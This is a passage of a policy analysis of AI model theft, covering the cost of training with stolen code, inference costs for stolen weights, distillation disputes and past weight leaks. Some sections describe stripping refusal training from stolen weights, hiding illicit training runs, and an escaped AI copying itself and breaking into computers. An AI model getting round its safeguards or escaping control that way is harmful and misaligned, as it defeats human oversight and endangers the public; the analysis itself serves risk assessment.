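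In Yudkowsky's scenario, French intelligence gives the stolen code to three corporations. Each would need $1.5 billion to $2 billion for its own training run, which a large French company could raise if it believed the code was worth it. The companies would still have to wait for chips like everybody else.

France's main weakness is that it depends for computing power on the United States, the country it would probably be stealing from. Epoch found that the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If Washington discovered the theft before the training run finished, it could press these companies to cut off the French customers and stop further sales of chips. A French thief would therefore do best to own the chips before starting.

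### A poor state under sanctions

North Korea might also be able to pay. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the training run would cost about that much at open-market prices.

But North Korea can't rent or buy AI chips on the open market. At the Chinese grey-market price, $1.5 billion buys 500 servers with a total of 4,000 B300s, roughly equal to 9,200 H100s. Those servers would take more than four years to finish the Grok-sized run, even if smugglers delivered them all and nothing broke down. A cluster equal to 160,000 H100s would need about 250 megawatts, nearly a tenth of North Korea's average electricity output by South Korean estimates.

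The invented figures used earlier included a 70% chance of "a state" paying for training. For North Korea, 5% might be more accurate, which would lower its chance of completing all five steps from 15% to about 1%. Its best option is probably to use a front company in a country where chips are easier to get.

### Stealing the computing time

A thief who has stolen the code might also try to train the model on other people's computers without permission, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency. Training a large model this way would be harder, because it needs chips with fast connections between them, while mining divides easily among thousands of scattered machines.

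A hacker who took over 64 H100s for a week would get about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, worth about $29,000. That would help a hobbyist, but the Grok-sized run would take about 32,000 such thefts. When chips are this scarce, nearly every cluster has a paying customer who will notice that it has stopped working.

Someone inside a leading company could take much more computing power. One per cent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would yield 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, slightly above the top of Epoch's range for GPT-4o. Researchers there run many experiments, so one more large job might not look strange for a few days. But over 90 days it would use about $100 million of computing that other teams wanted, and somebody would probably ask what it was for.

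### Whether anyone would notice

Epoch tracks large data centres through satellite images and building permits. It used images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, to help estimate that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The range is wide even though nobody was trying to hide the site, and satellite images don't show which program the chips are running.

A government or company that already has a large data centre can therefore hide the run among its normal work. Its staff would know a large run was under way, but few would need to know where the code came from. According to Epoch AI, the equivalent of 160,000 H100s was about a quarter of SpaceXAI's computing power at the end of 2025, and most of the world's AI computing power probably belongs to organisations other than the leading developers.

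A thief without a data centre has to build or rent one. Building one attracts attention because it requires power lines, cooling equipment and a large order for chips. If the thief rents, the provider can see how many chips they are using and who is paying, but may not know what they are training. Smuggled chips can be discovered later. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions barred B300s that were found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

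A smaller site is easier to hide. With 40,000 H100s the run would take about a year and use about 63 megawatts, and with 10,000 it would take four years and 16 megawatts. Developers have also been making their runs longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But chips and methods improve during a run, so beyond some length a developer would do better to start later with the improved ones.

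## How much stolen methods save, and how fast the cost falls

Code from a leading project contains methods that get more out of each chip, so a thief needs less computing power to train a given model. The saving depends on how fast the field's methods improve and how far the thief's own methods lag behind. If methods improve threefold a year, code from a project one year ahead cuts the computing power the thief needs by a factor of 3.

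### A saving in proportion to the budget

Suppose a state uses the stolen methods in the Grok-sized run, which costs about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. Training the same model with methods a year older would cost $2.1 billion, so the theft saves the state $1.4 billion. That is 140 times the $10 million that RAND allows for a single OC4 operation.

A hobbyist with $10,000 also gets three times as much from each chip. The stolen code cuts the cost of the run from about 210,000 times the hobbyist's budget to about 70,000 times, which is still far more than the hobbyist can afford. At best, the hobbyist can spend the $10,000 on a small model that would otherwise have cost $30,000, a gain of $20,000.

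Stolen methods cut the cost of the run from $2.1 billion to $700 million, so they make the difference only for a thief whose budget falls between those figures. If methods improved sixtyfold a year, the run would cost $42 billion without theft, and theft could matter even to the richest countries. The run would still cost $700 million with stolen methods, because they are at best as good as the leader's, so the hobbyist would still be short by a factor of 70,000.

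The multiplier is the yearly rate of improvement raised to the power of the thief's lag in years. The table gives it for four rates, which span the main published estimates.

| Thief's lag behind the leader | 3 times a year | 6 times | 16 times | 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| One year | 3 | 6 | 16 | 60 |
| Two years | 9 | 36 | 256 | 3,600 |

If the cost falls at the lower rates, a rival laboratory a few months behind gains little from one theft. Someone who relies on published methods is probably further behind, so a theft would stretch their budget more, but that budget is usually smaller.

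### Three estimates of the yearly fall

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a standard text. Loss falls as models get larger and train on more data, so they fitted a formula in which it also falls with time:

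loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here *N* is the size of the model, *D* the amount of training data and *t* the date in years. The other letters are constants estimated from the results, and *a* and *b* capture the improvement in methods. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year.

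This estimate covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not later stages such as reinforcement learning. The formula also assumes, falsely, that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by one of the study's co-authors, acknowledges that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or much too low.

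Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They placed 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 tests, then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Better methods raise b, and the yearly saving in compute is e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in b. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta built with the same methods. With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, the saving is about sixfold a year. But this figure depends heavily on k, and only three families of models were available to estimate it. One family alone gives a fourfold saving and another gives a twentyfold saving, while the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

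The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several ability levels, Aaron Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some rested on very few models. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

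Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the sixfold estimate, objected that two models with unusually wasteful training had inflated the result. Scher removed them, and the median stayed at 16 while the average fell to 44. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests. Newer models also use more computation to answer each question, so some of the computation apparently saved in training has moved to inference. But he agreed that threefold is too low for catching up.

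The catch-up rate is the better guide to when a hobbyist could afford to match a model somebody else has already built. But it doesn't reliably measure what stolen code is worth, because followers save compute in ways that have little to do with the leader's code, such as knowing that the result is possible and training on a stronger model's outputs.

Better training data may also explain much of the saving. Epoch AI's post points out that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ about a millionfold, although their designs are fairly similar. Tenfold is still the author's best guess for all stages of training combined, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he thinks developers' work on data accounts for a large part of it. A thief who copies the code but not the data may therefore get much less than the full saving.

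### Gains that appear only in large runs

All three estimates either assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, or rest on too little data to test it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against that assumption when they tried to identify the methods behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

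Researchers started with a small modern model, replaced its newer methods with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the newer methods they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Published estimates for other methods added less than another tenfold, bringing the total gain the researchers could explain in small runs to under 100-fold.

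They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with size. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Extending the trend to a typical large compute budget of 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The benefit of both changes depends on the size of the run.

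These numbers rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in measuring the trend would greatly change the result at full size. Epoch AI also notes in its post that models improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

If the claim is right, the thief's budget determines both how much compute they can buy and how much the stolen methods save. The hobbyist with $10,000 can afford about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly half the 2023 budget in the study, and so already gets most of the transformer's advantage from published methods. The stolen code would add newer methods that the leader developed for runs tens of thousands of times larger. If, for example, such a method cut the compute needed by a factor of three on a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP,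 and that factor shrank by a fifth with each tenfold reduction in compute, the hobbyist would save about 2%. A state repeating the full run would get the full threefold saving.

Small tests could also mislead the hobbyist about which methods to keep. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method may look unimpressive, or even harmful, until someone tries it on a large run. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the biggest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm, as described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

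### From $700 million to $100,000

A hobbyist who cannot afford a run today can wait for its price to fall. The wait is

years = ln(cost now ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

The cost of a $700 million run has to fall by a factor of 7,000 before someone with $100,000 can afford it. Cheaper hardware shortens the wait. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Gains from hardware and methods multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed, so if better methods alone cut the cost threefold a year, the two together cut it about 3.9-fold.

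| Yearly fall from better methods | Years to $100,000, methods alone | Years to $100,000, with cheaper hardware | Years to $10,000, with cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8.1 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| 6 times | 4.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 16 times | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 60 times | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The rate at which the cost falls affects the wait far more than the starting price does. If the cost falls threefold a year, October's rent of $2.74 an hour lengthens the wait by only about three months. If a dangerous model needed ten times as much compute as the Grok-sized run, the wait would be about two years longer at that rate, and about seven months longer if the cost fell sixtyfold a year.

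Some older prices are consistent with the top row. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better methods and hardware together cut the cost about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing time in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

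Chip rents have risen recently, so hardware does not get cheaper every year. The bottom row is even less certain, because it assumes that a rate measured over about two years will hold for another two and that strong models will remain available to learn from.

Scale-dependent methods could stop the fall altogether. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version, in which

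C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose better methods help only while the amount of training compute is larger than the quality of the methods, with both measured in arbitrary units. A model with an ability of 1,000,000 then takes 10,000 units of compute when the quality of the methods is 100, and 1,000 units when it is 1,000. Raising the quality to 10,000 saves nothing more, because a run of 1,000 units is too small to use the better methods. If real progress worked like this, better methods might cut the cost of a dangerous model tenfold and then stop helping before a hobbyist could afford it.

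But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have produced methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. People short of chips have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and if they found them, the floor would disappear.

Stealing code helps little if the thief must wait years to afford the training run. If published methods lag a year behind the leader's, they overtake a stolen copy after about a year, so a hobbyist who steals code today and waits eight years to use it gains nothing. A theft brings the run forward only if the thief can almost afford it already, and then by at most a year. An intelligence service that can already afford the run benefits immediately.

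### Bergal's scenario and the replies

In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Asya Bergal (2020) asked what would happen if falling costs let very many people build an unsafe AGI before anybody could build a safe one. She thought this most likely if a safe system was much harder to build than an unsafe one and if the main obstacle was software, not computing power. Individuals would also have to get access to much more computing power, and organisations would have to be bad at keeping their software secret. She had noticed that small teams soon reproduced large organisations' results with far fewer resources, and she doubted that those organisations could keep their code from a motivated, well-funded thief.

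One reader of Bergal's post replied that a few groups would be able to build AGI before many could, and that one of them probably would. Things would then quickly get much better or much worse, so the world might never reach the stage she described. The reader allowed two exceptions. A government ban might hold back the research for a time while computers kept improving, or somebody might find the right method when chips were already so plentiful that many people could use it at once.

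How fast the cost falls matters to this reply. If it falls threefold a year, about eight years separate the first $700 million run from the first $100,000 one, which leaves a long time for one of the few able groups to act. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the gap is about two years, so many more groups could do the same much sooner after the first few.

Another reader thought that only about one in a hundred of those able to build an unaligned AGI might do so, because laws or a shared understanding of the danger would deter the rest. About 100 groups would then be able to build one before any group did, which is close to Bergal's scenario. A third commenter doubted the figure because he had met two people who considered building AGI an important personal goal, and both alarmed him. Two people are too few to estimate a rate from, though the one in a hundred was also a guess.

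Another objection was that the first AGI might have little influence on its own. Its proponent imagined one system that cost $10 billion to deploy, 100 slightly weaker ones at $100 million each, and a million weaker still at $10,000 each. Each group costs $10 billion in total, and the weaker systems together have more influence than the best one. The objection is weaker if deploying a finished system costs little compared with developing it, since the owner could then run many copies of the best one.

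Readers also disagreed about the trend behind Bergal's worry. One argued that small teams had found easy savings because researchers' time had cost more than computing, so nobody had tried to make the programs efficient, and that developers would look for those savings themselves once computing became the larger expense. Another replied that it made no difference who found them, and that a result barely possible with an enormous amount of computing might need far less within a year if the method was new, or within a couple of years if it was already well known. The later estimates support the second view, since efficiency has kept improving quickly even though the largest runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

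### Wider access and a longer lead

Better methods help the leader as well as those who are behind. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) first described for training data. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance as its price falls. The performance effect lets everyone, including the leader, get a better model for the same money.

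Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, who all keep their spending constant. The investor reaches a new ability first, followed by the company, and by the time the individual reaches it, the investor has something better.

If the investor has $700 million, the company $7 million and the individual $10,000, and costs fall threefold each year, the company would reach the investor's present level in about four years and the individual in about ten. After those ten years, the investor's $700 million would buy what $49 trillion buys with today's methods. The investor would keep the same proportional advantage over the individual, while both would have much better models. In practice, the largest developers have also been raising their spending, which widens the gap, and they keep their best methods to themselves.

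Theft reduces the part of the lead that comes from secret methods, but not the part that comes from money. Secret methods may account for most of the lead over a state with a data centre, but they account for only a small fraction of the lead over a hobbyist.

A lead protects other people when the harm depends on who has the better system. For instance, a leading company could use its model to get flaws in widely used software repaired before someone with a weaker model could exploit them. If the cost falls threefold a year, a group with $70 million reaches the leader's present level in about two years with equally good methods, or three if its methods lag by a year. Stealing the code would cut the time to prepare from three years to two.

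Leaders can also lose their advantage when there is little left to improve. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one would be hardly more useful. If performance on a defensive task has a similar limit, weaker developers will eventually catch up, although a leader with more chips can still run more copies of its model.

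This protection fails when the danger depends on a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who can afford a model at that level gets the help, however far ahead the leader is. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable model of this kind may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly weaker one. Defenders then have to rely on controls outside AI, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or restrict access to the model or the chips.

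Loss of control is a harder case because, if every model above some level of ability is uncontrollable, the leader cannot safely use its own to defend against the others. A careful leader might refuse to build such a model, but the cost of building one would keep falling for everyone else. A pause would also give others time to catch up, and a thief who had taken the leader's code before the pause would have a head start.

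## What changes if the trained model is stolen or freely available

A thief who takes the trained weights does not have to pay for training, and free software can run models of a common design, so the only large expense left is inference.

In the invented figures used earlier, a hobbyist who starts from code has about a one in two million chance of getting a dangerous system to work and do harm. Suppose the hobbyist goes after weights instead. Anyone can compare finished models, so the chance of picking a good target rises from 0.5 to 1. Developers guard weights more closely than code, so the chance of stealing them might be 0.005, not 0.02. Getting a finished model to run is fairly easy, say 0.5, and the cost of training drops out. With the same 0.5 as before for the last step, the overall chance is

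1 × 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00125

or one in 800. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody has to steal them, and the chance is one in four, provided that the published model is capable enough to be dangerous.

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a rival could match trillions of dollars of investment by stealing one file of model weights. But he also wrote in 2024 that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods behind them, and that the danger was the theft of a model that could do AI research itself.

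### The price of one copy

A model can answer at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' own fast memory. Leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte. Supermicro (2026) sells a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, each with 180 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1.44 terabytes. That is enough for the weights and for the model's working memory while it handles requests.

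Laurent (2026), in *Data Center GPU Prices*, puts the price of such a server at $400,000 to $500,000. Buyers in a hurry may pay more, since the reseller Vipera lists one at $795,000 (*GIGABYTE G893-ZD1-AAX5 HGX™ B200 8-GPU SERVER*). Renting cost $9.52 per chip per hour on 28 November, or about $76 an hour for all eight, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

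In the table, a copy means one full set of weights loaded on one B200 server. The purchase price is $450,000 per server, and the power figure is the maximum for Nvidia's own version of the server.

| | 1 copy | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | 800 | 80,000 |
| Price to buy | $450,000 | $45 million | $4.5 billion |
| Rent for a day | $1,800 | $183,000 | $18 million |
| Rent for 30 days | $55,000 | $5.5 million | $548 million |
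| Rent for a year | $667,000 | $67 million | $6.7 billion |
| Power | 14 kilowatts | 1.4 megawatts | 143 megawatts |

A hobbyist with $10,000 could therefore run one copy for five and a half days. With $500,000, a hobbyist could rent the server for nine months or buy it. Sixteen H100s, which are older chips, could hold the same weights for less, at $47 an hour, but would answer fewer requests. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce this to eight H100s at $24 an hour, but would make the answers slightly worse. A model five times as large would need four B200 servers, which would rent for about $220,000 a month.

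Each copy can also work on several tasks at once, because the server handles many requests together. At sixteen H100s per copy, the 160,000 chips needed for the Grok-sized training run could hold 10,000 copies. If each copy worked on 100 tasks at once, the chips would run a million tasks in parallel. This is roughly how a developer that has just finished training can run what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called "millions" of copies.

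Renting AI chips has become much more expensive this year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a 120% rise for the B200 since January, while iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 111%, citing the same source as Asianet Newsable. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a company that rents out chips, raised its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50 an hour on 1 October. Such increases hardly matter to someone who needs one server for a week, but they matter a great deal to someone who needs thousands, who would also face a long wait. In June the head of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, said that the wait to buy 1,000 chips had reached 12 to 15 months, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026).

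### What a small thief could do with it

In the online exchange mentioned earlier, the participant who doubted that a small thief is very dangerous thought harmful use would take hundreds of millions of dollars of computing power. At November's rental prices, $300 million would run about 450 copies of the model for a year, or 5,500 for a month. The claim is right only if the harm requires running the model on that scale.

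Automating AI research probably takes many chips, even with a stolen model. Another participant imagined a leading country whose model could do most of that research, and which had enough chips to train a successor in four months and a far more powerful one in four more. A rival that stole the first model but had a fifth of the chips would need 20 months for each step, or 40 in total. The theft would save it the 18 months or so needed to build an equivalent model, but it would still finish long after the leader if the leader went at full speed.

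Generating written instructions for a weapon takes very little computing power. Nvidia claims its servers can produce a million tokens, or word fragments, for two cents with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model about an eighth the size of the one in the table. At a hundred times that price, ten million tokens, enough to fill about 75 long books, would cost $20. The claimed price applies to a server busy with many customers. A thief working alone would leave most of the machine idle, but renting it for a week would still cost only $13,000.

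The thief still has to carry out the instructions, and a written recipe leaves out much of the practical skill, as it did for bomb designers. A model can help with some of this by answering questions during the work, which would take one copy running for months rather than thousands running for a day. It cannot supply the materials. Cheap inference therefore does not make such a weapon cheap to build, but it does remove computing power as an obstacle.

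Hacking falls somewhere between the two. A single copy might find a flaw in widely used software that attackers could use against every organisation that had not fixed it. Breaking into thousands of organisations and staying hidden in each would take many copies or many skilled people.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens when models improve mainly by thinking for longer about each problem. If each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the owner of a given number of chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Stolen weights then lose much of their commercial value, because the thief still has to pay for inference. But they become more useful to someone who wants only a few tasks done. If a weaker model can solve a hard problem by thinking for a thousand times as long, a question that would have cost $1 costs $1,000,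 which a hobbyist can afford. More models then become capable enough to misuse, including some that are freely available. The gain is limited, since more thinking often stops helping after a few tenfold increases in inference.

If the danger is loss of control, the thief's budget may be a poor guide to the risk. The thief would only have to pay for the first copy, because a system that escaped could try to earn money or break into other computers to run more copies of itself. The participant who doubted that small thieves were dangerous replied that the developer would already be running the same model on far more chips, so if it was able and inclined to take over, it would probably do so there first, perhaps years earlier. This argument is persuasive if the two models are identical and similarly supervised, but less so if the developer watches its copy closely and the thief has retrained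 the stolen one to pursue a different goal.

Small-scale use is also much easier to hide. A customer who rents eight chips looks like thousands of others, and 800 chips would be normal for a startup. But ten thousand copies would need a large data centre and 143 megawatts of power. Even under the American rule of November 2026, a Chinese company can still rent about 750 H100s abroad, which could hold about 46 copies.

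### Taking the safeguards off

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs on their servers to check what customers ask and what the model answers. A thief leaves the checking programs behind. The refusals are part of the model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can undo the refusals with a little extra training, at a tiny fraction of the cost of making the model. In 2024 Palisade Research, an American group that studies AI risks, reported removing the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in half an hour on a single chip.

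OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss model. Its researchers trained a copy to be as useful as possible for harmful work in biology and hacking. The altered copy still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous in either field, and it was only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. Removing safeguards exposes the abilities a model already has, and further training can improve them, but in this test neither made a moderately capable model very dangerous.

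A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less to reveal. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute tested this in 2025 on models with about seven billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology with up to 300 million tokens of text, but they could still use the information when somebody supplied it. It is uncertain how well the method would work for a much larger model that can work out what it was never taught. If a company sells its model to biologists, leaving out the biology would also remove much of what they pay for.

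### Leaks from 2022 to 2024

People have stolen or leaked model weights several times, but no publicly known case involved a model that led the field. In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, a small company that sold AI writing and pictures, and copies of its image model soon circulated on file-sharing networks. The model could run on a good gaming computer, and hobbyists mixed its weights into models of their own.

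Meta's LLaMA spread in much the same way. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them. Within days a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop.

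In June 2023 two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta that the leak of its Llama model could help people commit fraud and write malicious software. There is little documented evidence that the leak itself led to either. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a question-answering tool on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters, but it is unclear whether they used leaked files. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, which made the effects of the leak harder to identify.

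In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and people who tried it were surprised by how good it was. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, built on Llama 2, and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral left it online, and the leak does not seem to have caused serious harm.

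These cases show how quickly weights spread, but not much about what a thief could do with a current model. Training the largest LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, around 1/900 of the compute for the Grok-sized run, and repeating it would now cost roughly $1 million. That model often failed at simple arithmetic. Current models can write and test large programs, as the conversion of Bun showed, so the absence of disasters after 2023 is weak evidence about what would follow a leak today.

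### How far behind the free models are

Anyone can now download models far better than LLaMA. Open-weight models lag the best closed ones, and researchers usually measure the lag by how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's result on a test. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

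The published lag may understate the real one, because a developer can train a model for well-known tests and leave it weaker at everything else. The lag is also counted from a closed model's release, so if a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, the public may wait seven to ten months after the company first had it.

The lag may now be growing. EconoTimes reported on 28 November that American limits on computing could delay the Chinese company Z.AI's GLM-5.5 model from November into 2027, and could stretch Moonshot AI's "release gap" from six months to a year or longer. These are forecasts of release dates, not of how good the models will be. But Chinese companies produce many of the strongest open-weight models, so delays there would affect hobbyists everywhere. Any of those companies could also stop publishing its weights.

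### Learning from another model's answers

Chinese companies have kept up with their American rivals despite having fewer good chips, and American officials and companies say distillation is part of the reason. In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of questions to an existing model, called the teacher, saves the answers, and trains its own model, called the student, to give similar ones. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* points out that the developer needs neither the teacher's code nor its weights. Answers that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the student can also learn how to reach a result.

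The method also works on a hobbyist's budget. Ten days after the LLaMA leak, a Stanford group announced that it had trained the smallest version to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The resulting model could imitate the style of the OpenAI model's answers to simple requests but was much less knowledgeable. A model trained this way can learn only from the answers that the questions elicit, and how much it can learn depends on how capable it was before the training.

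Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that in January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had done this to OpenAI. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in September 2025, the company replied that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages it used might have contained some of their output.

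In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic said it had traced the activity through request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours.

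If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10 (both figures are invented), 16 million exchanges would cost $320,000. That is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model, but the developer still has to train the student model. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and training compute in the period Denain and Wu studied. Distillation therefore saves a laboratory part of its work, but the laboratory still has to spend heavily on chips.

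The American government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic made a further accusation, against Alibaba. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese company's research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

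On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had used distilled data to train R1, which would make its claims about how little computing it needed misleading, and that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

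National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, said that developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In its full argument, which Chen and Li (2026) give in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the ministry defends the technique more than it disputes the particular campaigns.

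*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the next accusation on 30 September. OpenAI said it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users since July and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. In October, anonymous sources told The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had also relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published account records or training data that would let outsiders check these claims, and that similar answers from two models do not prove one learned from the other.

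Large-scale distillation seems likely to have taken place, since several companies and three government agencies describe the same kind of activity in some detail. However, the accusers have commercial and political reasons to blame distillation for their rivals' success, and it is far less clear how much it helped. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that the company expected distillation to help, but it does not show how much.

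Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect from its models by 90% to 99%. If other companies can do the same, and if distillation has kept the Chinese laboratories close behind the leading companies, open-weight models will fall further behind and stolen weights will become more valuable. A thief with the weights can generate any amount of training data, including the hidden reasoning, and the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account.

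### Who gets something they could not get otherwise

Suppose a company finishes a model in January and starts selling access in April, and an open-weight model matches it between August and November. A thief who copies the weights in January and has them running by February gets six to nine months of use before anybody can download an equivalent. If the thief doesn't have them running until July, that lead shrinks to one to four months. From April onwards the thief could also have paid for access, so the stolen copy then mainly offers freedom from safeguards, usage records and the risk of being cut off by the developer.

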